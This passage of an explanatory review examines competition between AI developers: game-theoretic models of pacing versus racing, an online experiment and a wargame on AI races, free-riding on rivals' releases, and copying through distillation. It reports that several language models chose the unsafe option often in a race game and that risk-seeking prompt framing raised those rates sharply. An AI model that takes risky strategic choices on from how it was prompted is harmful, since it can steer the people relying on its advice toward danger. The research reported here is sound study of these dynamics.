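Threats can also sustain riskier arrangements. If development is profitable enough that *a* exceeds the sum of the discount rate and the hazard, there is an equilibrium in which the firms take turns developing despite the danger, and both earn more than they would by pacing. Cooperation between firms therefore doesn't always lead to the safest pace. In the example, *a* is too small for this equilibrium to exist.

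### Slowing down late, or from an unequal start

Restraint is harder once capability has passed the safety threshold. The firms must then pause until safety catches up, while their profits stay flat and the danger remains. At a constant hazard of 0.9, two evenly matched firms would rather pause than race only if the wait is shorter than about 0.12 time units. A wait of that length carries an 11 percent chance of disaster. If the wait would be longer, they race, even though both would have preferred to pace had they started in time.

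Slowing down together is also harder when one company is ahead, because in the pacing equilibrium the leader gives up its advantage by waiting while the follower races to draw level. At the same hazard, a leader on the threshold will wait if the follower can catch up within about 0.59 time units. If its lead is larger, it races and keeps the lead, despite the risk.

This seems to conflict with Askell and colleagues, who expect close competition to make cooperation harder because a company that cuts corners can then overtake its rival. The two arguments concern different obstacles to cooperation. Companies are more tempted to break away when the gap is narrow, but the leader gives up more by letting its rival catch up when the gap is wide. A deal that preserved the leader's advantage would avoid that sacrifice, but the follower would have to accept permanently lower profits. In the model,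 the follower also has a reason to hurry, because if it slowed down, the leader would have to wait longer and would be less willing to hold back.

### Faster safety progress and more patient firms

Both cutoffs contain the factor 1 − *g*, so they fall as safety progress speeds up. A firm pacing at 80 percent of full speed gives up much less growth than one pacing at 20 percent. With the hazard held at 0.9 and the example's profit rates, joint pacing is impossible if safety advances at less than 10 percent of the maximum speed of development. Between 10 and 55 percent, both racing and pacing are equilibria, and above 55 percent only pacing is.

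Faster safety research therefore makes restraint more likely, but it also makes the restrained pace quicker. If the hazard starts at zero and rises with the distance above the threshold, faster safety research also makes racing less dangerous, because racing firms stay closer to the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh find that it still favours restraint on balance, but in this case the racing equilibrium can survive even when safety advances at almost the maximum speed of development.

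Patience matters when the hazard grows during a race, because the worst danger comes late and a firm that discounts the future heavily gives it little weight. In the example, where the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, lowering the discount rate from 3 to 2 raises the effective hazard from 0.9 to about 1.12. That is above the second cutoff, so racing is no longer an equilibrium. If the hazard is constant above the threshold, the discount rate has no effect on either cutoff.

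### How hidden models undermine restraint

The threat of retaliation works only if a firm finds out in time that its rival has sped up. Labs develop models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag, *L*, between developing a capability and deploying it. Until deployment, the capability is invisible to the other firm and creates neither profits nor danger.

A firm that secretly races therefore competes against a pacing rival for a period *L* after its improved models start to appear. In the example, with a constant hazard of 0.9, its profits grow during that period at *a* − *gb* = 1.5. Subtracting this growth from the discount rate and adding the hazard gives a net rate of 3 − 1.5 + 0.9 = 2.4. The rival then starts to race as well, and the net rate becomes 2.9. Measured from the moment the improved models appear, the firm's payoff is

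(1 − *e*<sup>−2.4*L*</sup>)/2.4 + *e*<sup>−2.4*L*</sup>/2.9.

The first term covers the period before the rival responds, and the second covers the race that follows. With no lag the total is 0.345, and as the lag grows it approaches 0.417. It reaches 0.400, the value of pacing, when *L* is about 0.61. If detection takes longer than that, cheating is worth more than pacing and restraint fails.

Retaliation fails at this point because it comes too late to remove the cheater's advantage. After 0.61 time units, the cheater has a lead of 0.30 in capability. The rival can match its speed but can't close the gap, so for as long as the race lasts, the cheater earns about 36 percent more profit than it would in a level race.

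The tolerable lag rises steeply with the danger, from 0.09 time units at a constant hazard of 0.6 to 0.27 at 0.75. At a hazard of 1 or more, firms can sustain pacing however long the lag, because racing leaves a firm worse off even if its rival never responds. Patience also lengthens the tolerable lag. At a hazard of 0.9, reducing the discount rate from 3 to 2 extends it from 0.61 to 0.98, because the firms care less about quick gains and more about the race that follows.

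These lags cannot be converted into months. If one time unit were a year, a discount rate of 3 would mean that firms valued next year's profits at a twentieth of this year's, which is unrealistic. The calculation shows that there is a limit and how it changes, but not how quickly real labs must detect a rival's progress.

The assumption that hidden AI models have no effect until deployment is also doubtful. Labs use unreleased models to help build the next ones, so a secret lead could grow faster than it does in the theoretical model, and the tolerable lag would be shorter. But a dangerous model might cause a disaster before it earns any money, which would make secret racing less attractive. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example to an independent evaluator working inside the company. That would shorten the lag if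 the evaluator can reliably measure what the lab has built.

### Doubts about whether a rival would ever stop

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm that slows down can speed up again if its rival doesn't slow down too. In *Racing to Ruin*, the earlier model by Fudenberg and Koh, stopping is permanent, so a firm that stops too soon risks being left behind for good. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and both know that they are rational, they stop by a definite point in every equilibrium. But if firms learn this only after a delay, there can be an equilibrium in which neither chooses to stop, and the race eventually ends in disaster.

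Trust matters separately from detection. In an extension of the model, each firm is either rational or of a type that never stops. If a firm thinks its rival is very unlikely to be rational, it races, and disaster is certain. With more trust, the firms can agree to stop on the same date, although racing to disaster remains an equilibrium. With still more trust, a firm is willing to stop first.

In one numerical example, a race quickly ends in disaster and a mutual stop is worth more than eight times as much as racing. Stopping can therefore be worthwhile even if a firm puts the chance that its rival is rational at only about 8 percent. Yet improving the speed of detection doesn't steadily help firms with this level of trust:

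- If news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 time units on average, the firms can stop together on an agreed date.
- If it takes between 0.56 and 2.3 units, they race to disaster in every equilibrium.
- If it takes less than 0.56 units, a firm is willing to stop first.

Faster news causes trouble in the middle range because each firm loses less by waiting. Each would rather keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped, and if both do this, neither stops. A firm can stop first and expect a rational rival to follow quickly only when news travels faster still. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore undo an agreement it was meant to support, at least where stopping is hard to reverse. This is a reason to let labs resume development if their rivals don't slow down.

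### More firms, and safety progress that depends on them

With more than two firms, restraint can still be self-enforcing if every firm sees what the others do. Fudenberg and Koh explain why in *Racing to Ruin*. The last firm still racing would prefer to stop, so when two are left, each knows that if it stops, the other will too. The same reasoning extends to three firms and to any larger number, but it requires every firm to understand the danger and see the others stop. In both of their models, the most capable firm determines the danger, so one lab that refuses to slow down can undo the restraint of all the others. In Gan's model, labs race harder as their number grows, and restraint by one lab achieves much less than a common rule.

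*Cooperating against Catastrophe* assumes that neither firm can affect how fast safety advances. Real labs pay for much of the relevant research, and because each benefits from what the others discover, each has an incentive to free-ride on the others' safety work. The threshold would then rise more slowly, making pacing less attractive. Safety researchers may also need access to the newest AI models. If so, pausing capability development would slow safety research, and waiting would reduce the danger less than the paper assumes.

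The model also assumes that pacing is completely safe. If pacing still carried a hazard of 0.4, the firms in the example would be indifferent between pacing and racing at a hazard of 0.9. They would prefer pacing only if it lowered the hazard by more than 0.5, enough to outweigh the lost growth.

### Disagreement about the danger and losses to other people

The model requires firms to agree on how likely a disaster is, but they don't need to know exactly when it would happen. Suppose one firm puts the hazard at 0.9 and the other at 0.4. The second firm values a mutual race at 0.417 and mutual pacing at 0.400, so it races even if it is certain that its rival would pace. In that case, better evidence about the danger could slow development more than any promise between the firms.

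Labs must also agree on where the safety threshold is. If one lab thinks current safety methods can handle more capable models than its rival thinks they can, a pace it considers responsible will look like racing to the rival. *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (2026) describes a similar problem in games where a group avoids disaster only if enough members contribute. A known threshold gives players a target to coordinate on, which they lose when the threshold is uncertain. The paper cites experiments by Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) in which cooperation depended on whether this uncertainty was below a critical range. A published test that all labs accept as the limit could serve as such a target, even if nobody is sure it marks the true point of danger.

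Labs may also disagree about whose lead is more dangerous. An article in Lawfare observes that each frontier lab might believe it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the hazard depends only on how far the frontier is ahead of safety, not on which firm leads. If each lab thinks a rival's lead is more dangerous than its own, slowing alone looks even worse to each of them than it does in the model.

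Finally, the firms count only their own lost profits, not the harm to anyone else. If only a third of disasters ended the firms' profits and the rest left those profits untouched, a hazard of 0.9 would count as 0.3 in their decisions, and they would race. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about losses to society. Liability could have a similar effect by making firms pay for more of those losses.

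The prospect of a larger disaster doesn't always encourage restraint, even if it would destroy the firms. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a race in which the loser gets almost nothing and a catastrophe hurts both sides equally, whoever causes it. Each side expects the same harm from a catastrophe whether it deploys first or waits, so making the catastrophe worse doesn't deter either of them. Tan assumes that the rival will press ahead anyway. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, a firm can slow its rival by slowing down itself, and a firm in second place still earns profits. Self-interest is therefore more likely to slow AI companies if they expect to survive coming second and believe that slowing down will lead their rivals to do the same.

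## How do people and AI models behave in experimental AI races?

The models of restraint above assume that a company will hold back if it sees its rival doing so. Experiments can test whether people behave that way, but only in games far simpler than the AI industry. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), strangers paired online each ran an imaginary company in a technology race.

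### The rules of the race

In every round, both players simultaneously choose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moves a player's company forward one step and Unsafe moves it one and a half. The players also share 4 points in proportion to their speed, and a Safe player loses 1 point for its precautions. Two Safe players get 1 point each, and two Unsafe players get 2 each. If their choices differ, the Safe player gets 0.6 and the Unsafe player 2.4.

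Choosing Unsafe earns a player more points in every round, whatever the other player does. At the end, the player who is furthest ahead wins a prize of 100 points, or both get 50 if they tie. A winning or tied player may then suffer a setback that wipes out everything it earned in the race. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which that player chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version of the game. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who chose Unsafe half the time has a 30 percent chance of losing everything. A player who finishes second can't suffer a setback and keeps the points from each round.

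The race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth round and each later one, it has a 20% chance of ending, so it lasts nine rounds on average and players don't know which round will be the last. Between rounds, players see each other's latest choice, progress, points and accumulated risk.

If each player sticks to one choice throughout, a player can expect these points:

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe |
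|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

When the maximum is 10 percent, Unsafe is always better for each player and two Unsafe players earn slightly more than two Safe ones, so there is no dilemma. At 60 and 90 percent, the race is a stag hunt. It would be a prisoner's dilemma at a maximum between about 13 and 51 percent, but the experiment didn't include that range.

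Players can also change their choice between rounds, which makes it easy to exploit someone who always plays Safe. A rival who plays Unsafe once and Safe afterward wins by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, that rival has a 10 percent chance of a setback and can expect about 99 points, compared with 59 for playing Safe throughout.

### What people chose

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a platform for paid online studies. Of these, 340 finished the experiment, and the main analysis covers 338. After the first round, participants chose Unsafe 64.0 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, 55.8 percent when it was 60 percent, and 56.4 percent when it was 90 percent.

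The researchers registered two main predictions before collecting data, and the results supported neither. They expected people to play Safe more often at 90 percent risk than at 60 percent, and they expected a person's appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to affect how they played.

The researchers added the 10 percent version after seeing early results. In a simple comparison, people chose Unsafe significantly more often in that version, but the difference was no longer significant once the analysis accounted for the players' backgrounds and for the link between two players in the same race. In the 10 percent version, 69 percent of the players were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent version. So a ninefold increase in the maximum risk had at most a modest effect.

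The rival's last move predicted people's choices better. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen it. For a player otherwise equally likely to choose Safe or Unsafe, that means a 70 percent chance of Unsafe instead of 50 percent. Some of this may reflect differences between pairs, since two players who both like risk will often choose Unsafe together. When the researchers gave each pair its own baseline, the estimated effect fell by roughly half. For a player who had just chosen Safe, it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

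With this kind of reciprocity, one player's risk-taking encourages the other's, which speeds up the race, but a Safe move also makes a Safe reply more likely.

The evidence that falling behind makes players more likely to choose Unsafe is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step behind instead of level raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, but that estimate is barely significant in one version of the analysis and not in another. Players who had just chosen Unsafe were more likely to choose it again if they were ahead. A simpler analysis that combines these cases finds no clear effect of position.

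Falling behind could still make players take more risks. Choosing Unsafe moves a player forward, so the leaders include many people who were already inclined to take risks, which could hide the effect. To separate the effect of falling behind from players' existing inclinations, an experiment would have to put players ahead or behind at random. The researchers also looked for the effects of position and of the rival's last move only after their registered predictions had failed, so both need a new test.

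### Four strategies that might explain the choices

To interpret these results, Fernández Domingos and Han built a model with four strategies. One always plays Safe and another always plays Unsafe. The third opens with Safe and the fourth with Unsafe, and both then copy the rival's previous move. Such copying strategies, known as tit-for-tat, are also common in experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

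The model simulates a population of 100 players who tend to adopt strategies that earn more than their own and occasionally switch at random. When maximum risk is 10 percent, the most common strategy is to always play Unsafe. At 60 percent, it is to open with Unsafe and then copy the other player. Two players who both do this always play Unsafe, so the race is no safer than at 10 percent.

When the risk is 90 percent, the strategy that prevails is to play Safe first and then copy the rival's previous move. Two players who use it both play Safe throughout. Against a rival who always plays Unsafe, a player using it stays half a step behind for the whole race. This is an advantage, because the player escapes the setback and earns 16.6 points in nine rounds, compared with an expected 6.8 from playing Unsafe from the start.

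People switched less sharply. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, rebuilt the model and found that its main version predicts Unsafe rates of 99, 98 and 2 percent at the three levels of risk, while the actual rates were 64, 56 and 56 percent. The model comes close to the data only if its players barely respond to what they earn. In the best-fitting version, when a player compares earnings with someone who earns 50 points more, the player copies that person's strategy only 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The four strategies plausibly describe how people play, but much of the good fit comes from this added randomness.

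### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues, including both researchers behind the human experiment, also had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the game. Five of the seven were small, cheap models rather than their makers' best. Each model played 30 two-player races against a copy of itself.

Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The rate was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5, 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73 and 83 percent for the three Gemini models. The models also differed in how they responded to risk. The next table gives the percentage of Unsafe choices over whole races for five of the models, and from the second round onwards for people.

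| Player | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100.0 | 80.1 | 69.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0 | 72.3 | 53.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 83.8 | 70.8 | 62.6 |
| People | 64.0 | 55.8 | 56.4 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 57.7 | 49.6 | 56.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 12.3 | 15.1 | 14.5 |

The Gemini models became more cautious as the risk rose, while the two OpenAI models hardly responded to it. Claude Opus 5 responded most sharply, choosing Unsafe almost every time at 10 percent risk and almost never at 90 percent. This pattern also gives the highest combined earnings for two players who each stick to one choice.

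Each language model's play was less varied than people's. Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds of each race into eleven common patterns, excluding the roughly one-eighth of races that fit none of them. The human players used all eleven patterns, while Claude Opus 5 used only two, and three patterns covered 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's play.

A model can also match the human average for different reasons. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about as often as people did, but its rival's last move was a weak predictor of its choices. In a statistical analysis of five predictors, that move accounted for 48 percent of the predictive weight for people, 51 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 and only 7 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. For GPT-5-nano, the gap between the players was the strongest predictor. Even for people, though, all five predictors together classified only 54 percent of choices correctly, on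 a measure where chance gives 50.

Instructions had a far larger effect. When the prompt described the company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious, the Unsafe rate rose by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A company that asked such a model for advice on racing might therefore get advice that reflects the attitude to risk it had written into the prompt.

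It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not one of the seven. It correctly answered 97 percent of questions about the rules, but only 22 percent of those that required it to update the state of the race and 17 percent of those about expected payoffs. Changing the story around the game changed its choices when the letter P stood for Safe and Q for Unsafe, but not when the letters were swapped. A sequence of moves that looks strategic may therefore result from the wording of the prompt.

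### Races with three to five players

Two of the OpenAI models also played in larger groups, for a total of 180 races. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16 percent of the time with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84, 87 and 84 percent of the time. Neither model became steadily more or less cautious as the group grew.

These races can't settle the disagreement between Gan and Polborn over whether more competitors make a race more dangerous. The players share the same 4 points per round however many there are, so adding players also changes the payoffs. Three Safe players each gain a third of a point per round, while five each lose a fifth.

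Without any description of the executive, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33 percent of the time when it was last and 20 percent when it was leading or tied for the lead, a pattern resembling the fear of falling behind. When the executive was described as risk-seeking, the pattern reversed, and the model chose Unsafe 63 percent of the time when leading and 50 percent when last. Pham and colleagues suspect that this happened because players who often choose Unsafe end up in front, as in the human game. Without a description of the executive, GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe 84 to 87 percent of the time in every position.

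### What the laboratory race leaves out

The setback in this game affects only a player who wins or ties, so a player can avoid it by coming second. In most of the models in earlier sections, a catastrophe harms every competitor, including those who lose the race. People's weak response to the size of the risk in this game is therefore poor evidence of how they would respond to a shared disaster.

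The stakes were also small. The 100-point prize was worth £2, and choosing Unsafe earned an extra 2.8 pence a round. Players could not talk to each other, sign an agreement or leave the race, and they did not answer to investors, customers or regulators. The experiment can show that individuals tend to match a rival's risk-taking, but a company's board might override that tendency, or strengthen it if investors punish the company for falling behind. Governments have other goals, such as military security. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest adding monitoring, liability or a coordinated slowdown to the game in future experiments, which would test more directly what could break a cycle of Unsafe moves.

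The game also doesn't measure how much sooner a technology would arrive, because choosing Unsafe doesn't make the race end sooner. But it does show pressure to go faster. Players chose Unsafe 58 percent of the time overall, so they advanced about 29 percent faster than if they had always played Safe.

### A wargame with companies and governments

Role-playing games can include the teams, negotiations and secret plans that the laboratory race lacks. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes 43 sessions of one such game, Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Each session usually had 8 to 12 participants, split into teams representing governments and technology companies. Each turn, the teams chose policies and divided up their research effort, and could keep some decisions secret.

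No team delayed the most advanced kind of AI in the game because of safety concerns, although the facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost every session. In a few sessions, teams agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly. The facilitator could then secretly ask each party whether it would comply, and usually at least one defected. In quite a few sessions, the team or alliance in second place attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. Fear of falling behind can therefore lead to sabotage as well as haste, and sabotage may slow the leader down but also widen the conflict.

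This evidence is less systematic than the laboratory results. It comes from the recollections of three facilitators who helped design the game and wrote the paper, and they kept written records of only 17 of the 43 sessions. Apart from the finding that no team delayed, they mostly describe outcomes as "common" or "usual" without counting them.

The game's design also favours racing. Each team has victory conditions, and a session lasts less than five hours on average, so teams have little reason to wait. Participants often knew the subject well, and at least 39 sessions included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. But they were acting as they imagined executives and officials would, so their choices partly reflect their existing beliefs about how companies and governments behave.

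## Can a company gain by letting a rival go first?

In the laboratory race, a player who came second escaped the setback. A real company can also do well by coming second. It can free-ride on a rival by waiting to see whether the rival's product turns out to be safe and profitable, or by copying what the rival has built. A leader that expects to bear the cost and risk of an advance while others share the reward has less reason to hurry.

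### A product nobody wants to launch first

Suppose two firms could launch the same new product, which has a 60 percent chance of being safe. A firm that goes first earns 100 if the product is safe and loses 110 if it isn't, so it can expect 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 110 = 16. A firm that waits earns 80 by copying the rival's product if it proves safe, and launches nothing and loses nothing if it doesn't, so it can expect 0.6 × 80 = 48. Waiting reduces the expected gain from a safe product by 12 but avoids an expected loss of 44 from an unsafe one.

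Launching first is profitable, but each firm would rather the other did it, and if neither launches, both earn nothing. There is an equilibrium in which one firm launches and the other waits, but because the firms are identical, nothing determines which one launches first.

If the firms can keep waiting, the likely result is delay. Suppose each values a profit 10 percent less for every year it has to wait. Waiting a year then costs a firm about 1.6, a tenth of the 16 it would get by launching now. If the rival launches first, the firm gets 48 instead, a gain of 32. A 5 percent chance of that gain is worth 1.6, so the firm will wait only if the rival is at least 5 percent likely to launch that year. In the equilibrium where both firms behave alike, each launches at a rate of 5 percent a year, and the product takes ten years to arrive on average. Economists call this a waiting game, and Dasgupta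 (1988), in *Patents, Priority and Imitation or, the Economics of Races and Waiting Games*, treated it as the counterpart of a race.

The firms could end the standoff with a deal in which the follower pays the leader 16, perhaps as a licence fee, leaving each with 32. Making copying less profitable would also work, since going first is the better choice if a copier earns less than about 27 from a safe product. A third solution is a free test that never rejects a safe product and catches at least 73 percent of unsafe ones. A firm that used the test before launching could expect 48 or more, so it would no longer need to wait for its rival to find out whether the product is safe.

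### When firms release too early, too late or at the right time

Choi and colleagues add a first-mover advantage, which can turn the waiting game back into a race. In their model, two firms each have an AI system that may be unsafe. In the first of two periods, each firm either releases its system or tests it privately and decides in the second period whether to release it. The test never rejects a safe system but misses some unsafe ones. Releasing a system always reveals whether it is safe, and the firm withdraws an unsafe system after one period.

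AI firms build on similar methods, so if one firm's system has a flaw, its rival's is more likely to have one too. If one firm releases early and its system proves safe, the firm keeps more than half of the market when its rival joins. Firms that release at the same time split the profits and the losses.

The table below applies the paper's formulas to four invented cases in which the systems are either both safe or both unsafe. A safe system earns 100 per period for a firm that has the market to itself, and an unsafe one costs 100. The last four columns give one firm's expected profit over both periods.

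| Case | Chance unsafe | First mover keeps | Test catches | Both release early | Release early alone | Wait while rival releases | Both wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 60% | 90% | 90% | 10 | 16 | 4 | 14.3 |
| Fear of missing out | 60% | 80% | 90% | 10 | 12 | 8 | 14.3 |
| Free-riding | 60% | 60% | 70% | 10 | 4 | 16 | 4.7 |
| High risk | 75% | 90% | 90% | −12.5 | −27.5 | 2.5 | 5.4 |

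In the race, for example, a firm that releases alone has a 40 percent chance of earning 100 in the first period and 90 in the second, and a 60 percent chance of losing 100. Its expected payoff is 76 − 60 = 16. The firm that waits gets the remaining tenth of the market only if the system is safe, so its expected payoff is 4.

Each firm then earns more by releasing early, whatever its rival does, although both would earn more if both waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Choi and colleagues call the result a race to the bottom.

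When the first mover keeps 80 percent of the market instead of 90, the game becomes a stag hunt, in which a firm does best to wait if its rival waits and to release if its rival releases. If both firms release early in this situation, Choi and colleagues call it a race driven by FOMO, the fear of missing out. A rival's release makes a firm's own release more attractive because the two would share any loss, and because waiting would leave the firm with a small part of the market. They find that such races greatly widen the range of conditions in which firms release too early.

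The free-riding case is also a prisoner's dilemma, but the temptation is to hold back. The first mover's advantage is small and the test is poor, so each firm would rather let its rival find out whether the technology is safe. Each waits whatever the other does, so each gets a payoff of 4.7 when both could have had 10. If the test were even worse, catching only 60 percent of unsafe systems, each firm would get just 0.8 if both waited, so one would go first.

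In the high-risk case, waiting is best for each firm separately and for both together, so competition doesn't change when they release. Suppose, as in the table, that an unsafe system costs a firm as much as a safe one earns in one period, and that the two periods count equally. Competition then never affects timing if the chance that a system is unsafe is above about 73 percent. It doesn't affect timing below 50 percent either, because both firms release immediately, as they would if they were maximising their joint profit. Between those levels, racing tends to give way to free-riding as the risk rises.

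Similar technology can strengthen both a firm's incentive to release first and its incentive to wait. If one firm's system is safe, its rival's probably is too, so the firm can expect competition later and has more to gain from an early lead. But the rival's release also tells the firm more about the safety of its own system, which is a reason to wait. Even when the risks are unrelated, a firm may wait in the hope that its rival's system proves unsafe, leaving the firm with the whole market.

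In all of these cases, "too early" and "too late" mean earlier or later than would maximize the firms' joint profit. If an unsafe system would do enormous damage to other people and the two periods count equally, it would be best for society if both firms waited. Free-riding would then bring about this delay, even though each firm would be waiting for its own gain.

Liability can align the firms' joint interest with society's if a firm must pay *D*/(1 + *C*) for an unsafe system, where *D* is the total damage and *C* is the customers' benefit from a safe system, both measured in units of the firm's profit. The same condition applies to a firm with no rivals. Whether courts would make AI companies pay that much is a separate question. Even that payment doesn't remove each firm's temptation to beat the other. To address that temptation, Choi and colleagues suggest reducing the first-mover advantage,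 for example by providing public support for open AI models, encouraging more varied technology or regulating releases directly.

Whether firms ever wait too long to release depends on a model's assumptions. In *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (2026), each firm's AI system improves the longer the firm works on it, but an early release gives the firm a first-mover advantage, so firms always release sooner than would be best for society. In the model by Choi and colleagues, firms sometimes wait too long because they can learn from a rival's release.

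That lesson is useful only if the danger appears quickly and the firm can withdraw its product. Waiting for a rival to try first offers little protection against a disaster that would harm both companies or that develops years after release. This free-riding also delays release rather than research, because a lab can keep training its own model while it watches how customers use a rival's.

### Why copying discourages research

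Copying, by contrast, reduces the reward for research itself. Arrow (1962) argued in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* that anyone who buys information can reproduce it at little or no cost and compete with the seller. Buyers also can't judge what it is worth until they have seen it, and by then they no longer need to pay. Patents help only partly, because using an invention reveals something about it and employees take what they know to other firms.

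Arrow imagined an inventor who discovers, after elaborate tests, that a certain metal resists heat. The inventor might charge people who use the metal for that purpose, but could hardly charge a second inventor who reads about the discovery and tries similar metals. An AI lab that shows a new training method works gives its rivals the same kind of hint, even if it keeps the details secret.

Arrow concluded that private firms will invest too little in research, because it is risky and they capture only part of its value. The shortfall is greatest in basic research, which is used mainly as a starting point for other research. But once a discovery exists, society gains most if everyone can use it freely. When knowledge leaks to other firms, they can adopt it sooner, though the prospect of leaks also discourages firms from inventing.

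In *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (2013), Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen separated two effects of US companies' research on other firms. The research helped firms that used similar technology, which leads companies to do too little of it, and took customers away from competitors, which leads them to do too much. The first effect was larger, and the estimated return to society was at least twice the return to the company. That estimate covers ordinary industrial research and leaves out any risk of disaster, so it doesn't show that AI research is too slow.

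Copying may also change which advances a leader pursues. Katz and Shapiro (1987), in *R&D Rivalry with Licensing or Imitation*, modelled two firms competing to develop an innovation that the loser might also benefit from. In their model, industry leaders tended to develop minor innovations, but they developed major ones only if imitation was difficult. If AI fits that pattern, easy copying would discourage leaders from pursuing major advances more than minor ones.

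### How much do AI companies copy?

A company can copy some of an AI model's abilities without access to the model's code or its weights, the numbers it learns in training. In distillation, the company sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Labs routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. According to Anthropic, a competitor can acquire powerful capabilities this way in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost of developing them itself.

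MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A leader can't count on a long period without imitation if a rival starts copying that quickly, although the rival still has to train and release its own model.

In September, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies of distillation, including those three. Their joint advisory (2026) describes it as the core of the companies' development strategy and says it significantly shortens their timelines and cuts the cost of training a frontier model. The agencies and Anthropic both have an interest in portraying Chinese progress as copied. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the agencies' and Anthropic's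 disclosures don't measure how much China's AI industry as a whole owes to distillation.

The accused companies have good reason to look for shortcuts. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and another Chinese developer, Zhipu AI, combined.

Leaders can make copying harder. In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026), Anthropic reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99 percent. If these defences last, they should slow copiers, but they should also make leading more profitable, which gives the leader a reason to invest more and go faster. A copier might still learn most of what it needs from a small number of well-chosen answers, so its capability may fall by less than the amount of data it collects.

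### How long does a lead last?

The value of a lead depends on how soon customers can get something similar elsewhere. One measure is how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lag behind the leading models. Several of the accused companies release their models this way, so competition soon pushes the price of using them towards the cost of the computing power needed to run them.

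The estimates vary with the test:

| Source | Date | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* | October 2025 | General capability | about 3 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General capability | 4 |
| Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), reporting work by the UK's AI Security Institute | August 2026 | Cyber capability | 4 to 7 |
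| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber capability | 6 to 7 |

The later figures cover only cyber skills, so the rise from three months to seven doesn't prove that open-weight models are falling further behind. The general comparisons may also understate the lag. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't access. One possible reason is that developers tune their models to the public tests.

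A lead of a few months can determine whether a model is worth building. Suppose a new model costs $1 billion to develop and earns $200 million a month until an open-weight equivalent appears, after which it earns nothing. It has to stay ahead for five months to break even. With a four-month lead it loses $200 million, and with a seven-month lead it makes $400 million.

Copying lowers the reward for each advance, which slows the leader. But it can also speed up a lab that has decided to stay in the business. If each model earns a premium for only a few months, the lab needs the next one sooner to keep earning a premium.

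A lab that wants to slow down is less threatened by companies that copy its models than by rivals that do their own research. A company that relies on distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, can catch up with a paused leader but then has little left to copy. It can pass the leader only by doing its own research, and nobody outside these companies knows how much research they could do with the computing power they have.

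### Keeping a model out of reach

A leading lab can also protect its work by not selling access to its model, since outsiders can't distil a model they can't use. This delays the model's release but not the lab's own research, and the lab may pull further ahead because its rivals have nothing new to learn from.

There is little evidence that labs hold models back for fear of being copied. *Beware delaying public deployment* tentatively argues that Anthropic should have released Claude Mythos soon after training it, and suggests that unnecessary delays may already have begun. But a lab may also delay a release to prevent misuse, so this case doesn't show that fear of copying was the cause. To identify that motive, researchers would need to see internal decisions, or to find that labs delay most when a model is easiest to copy.

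### Why has the frontier kept moving?

Labs have continued to build better models through two years of alleged large-scale distillation, which is an obvious objection to the argument about copying. They may have continued for several reasons.

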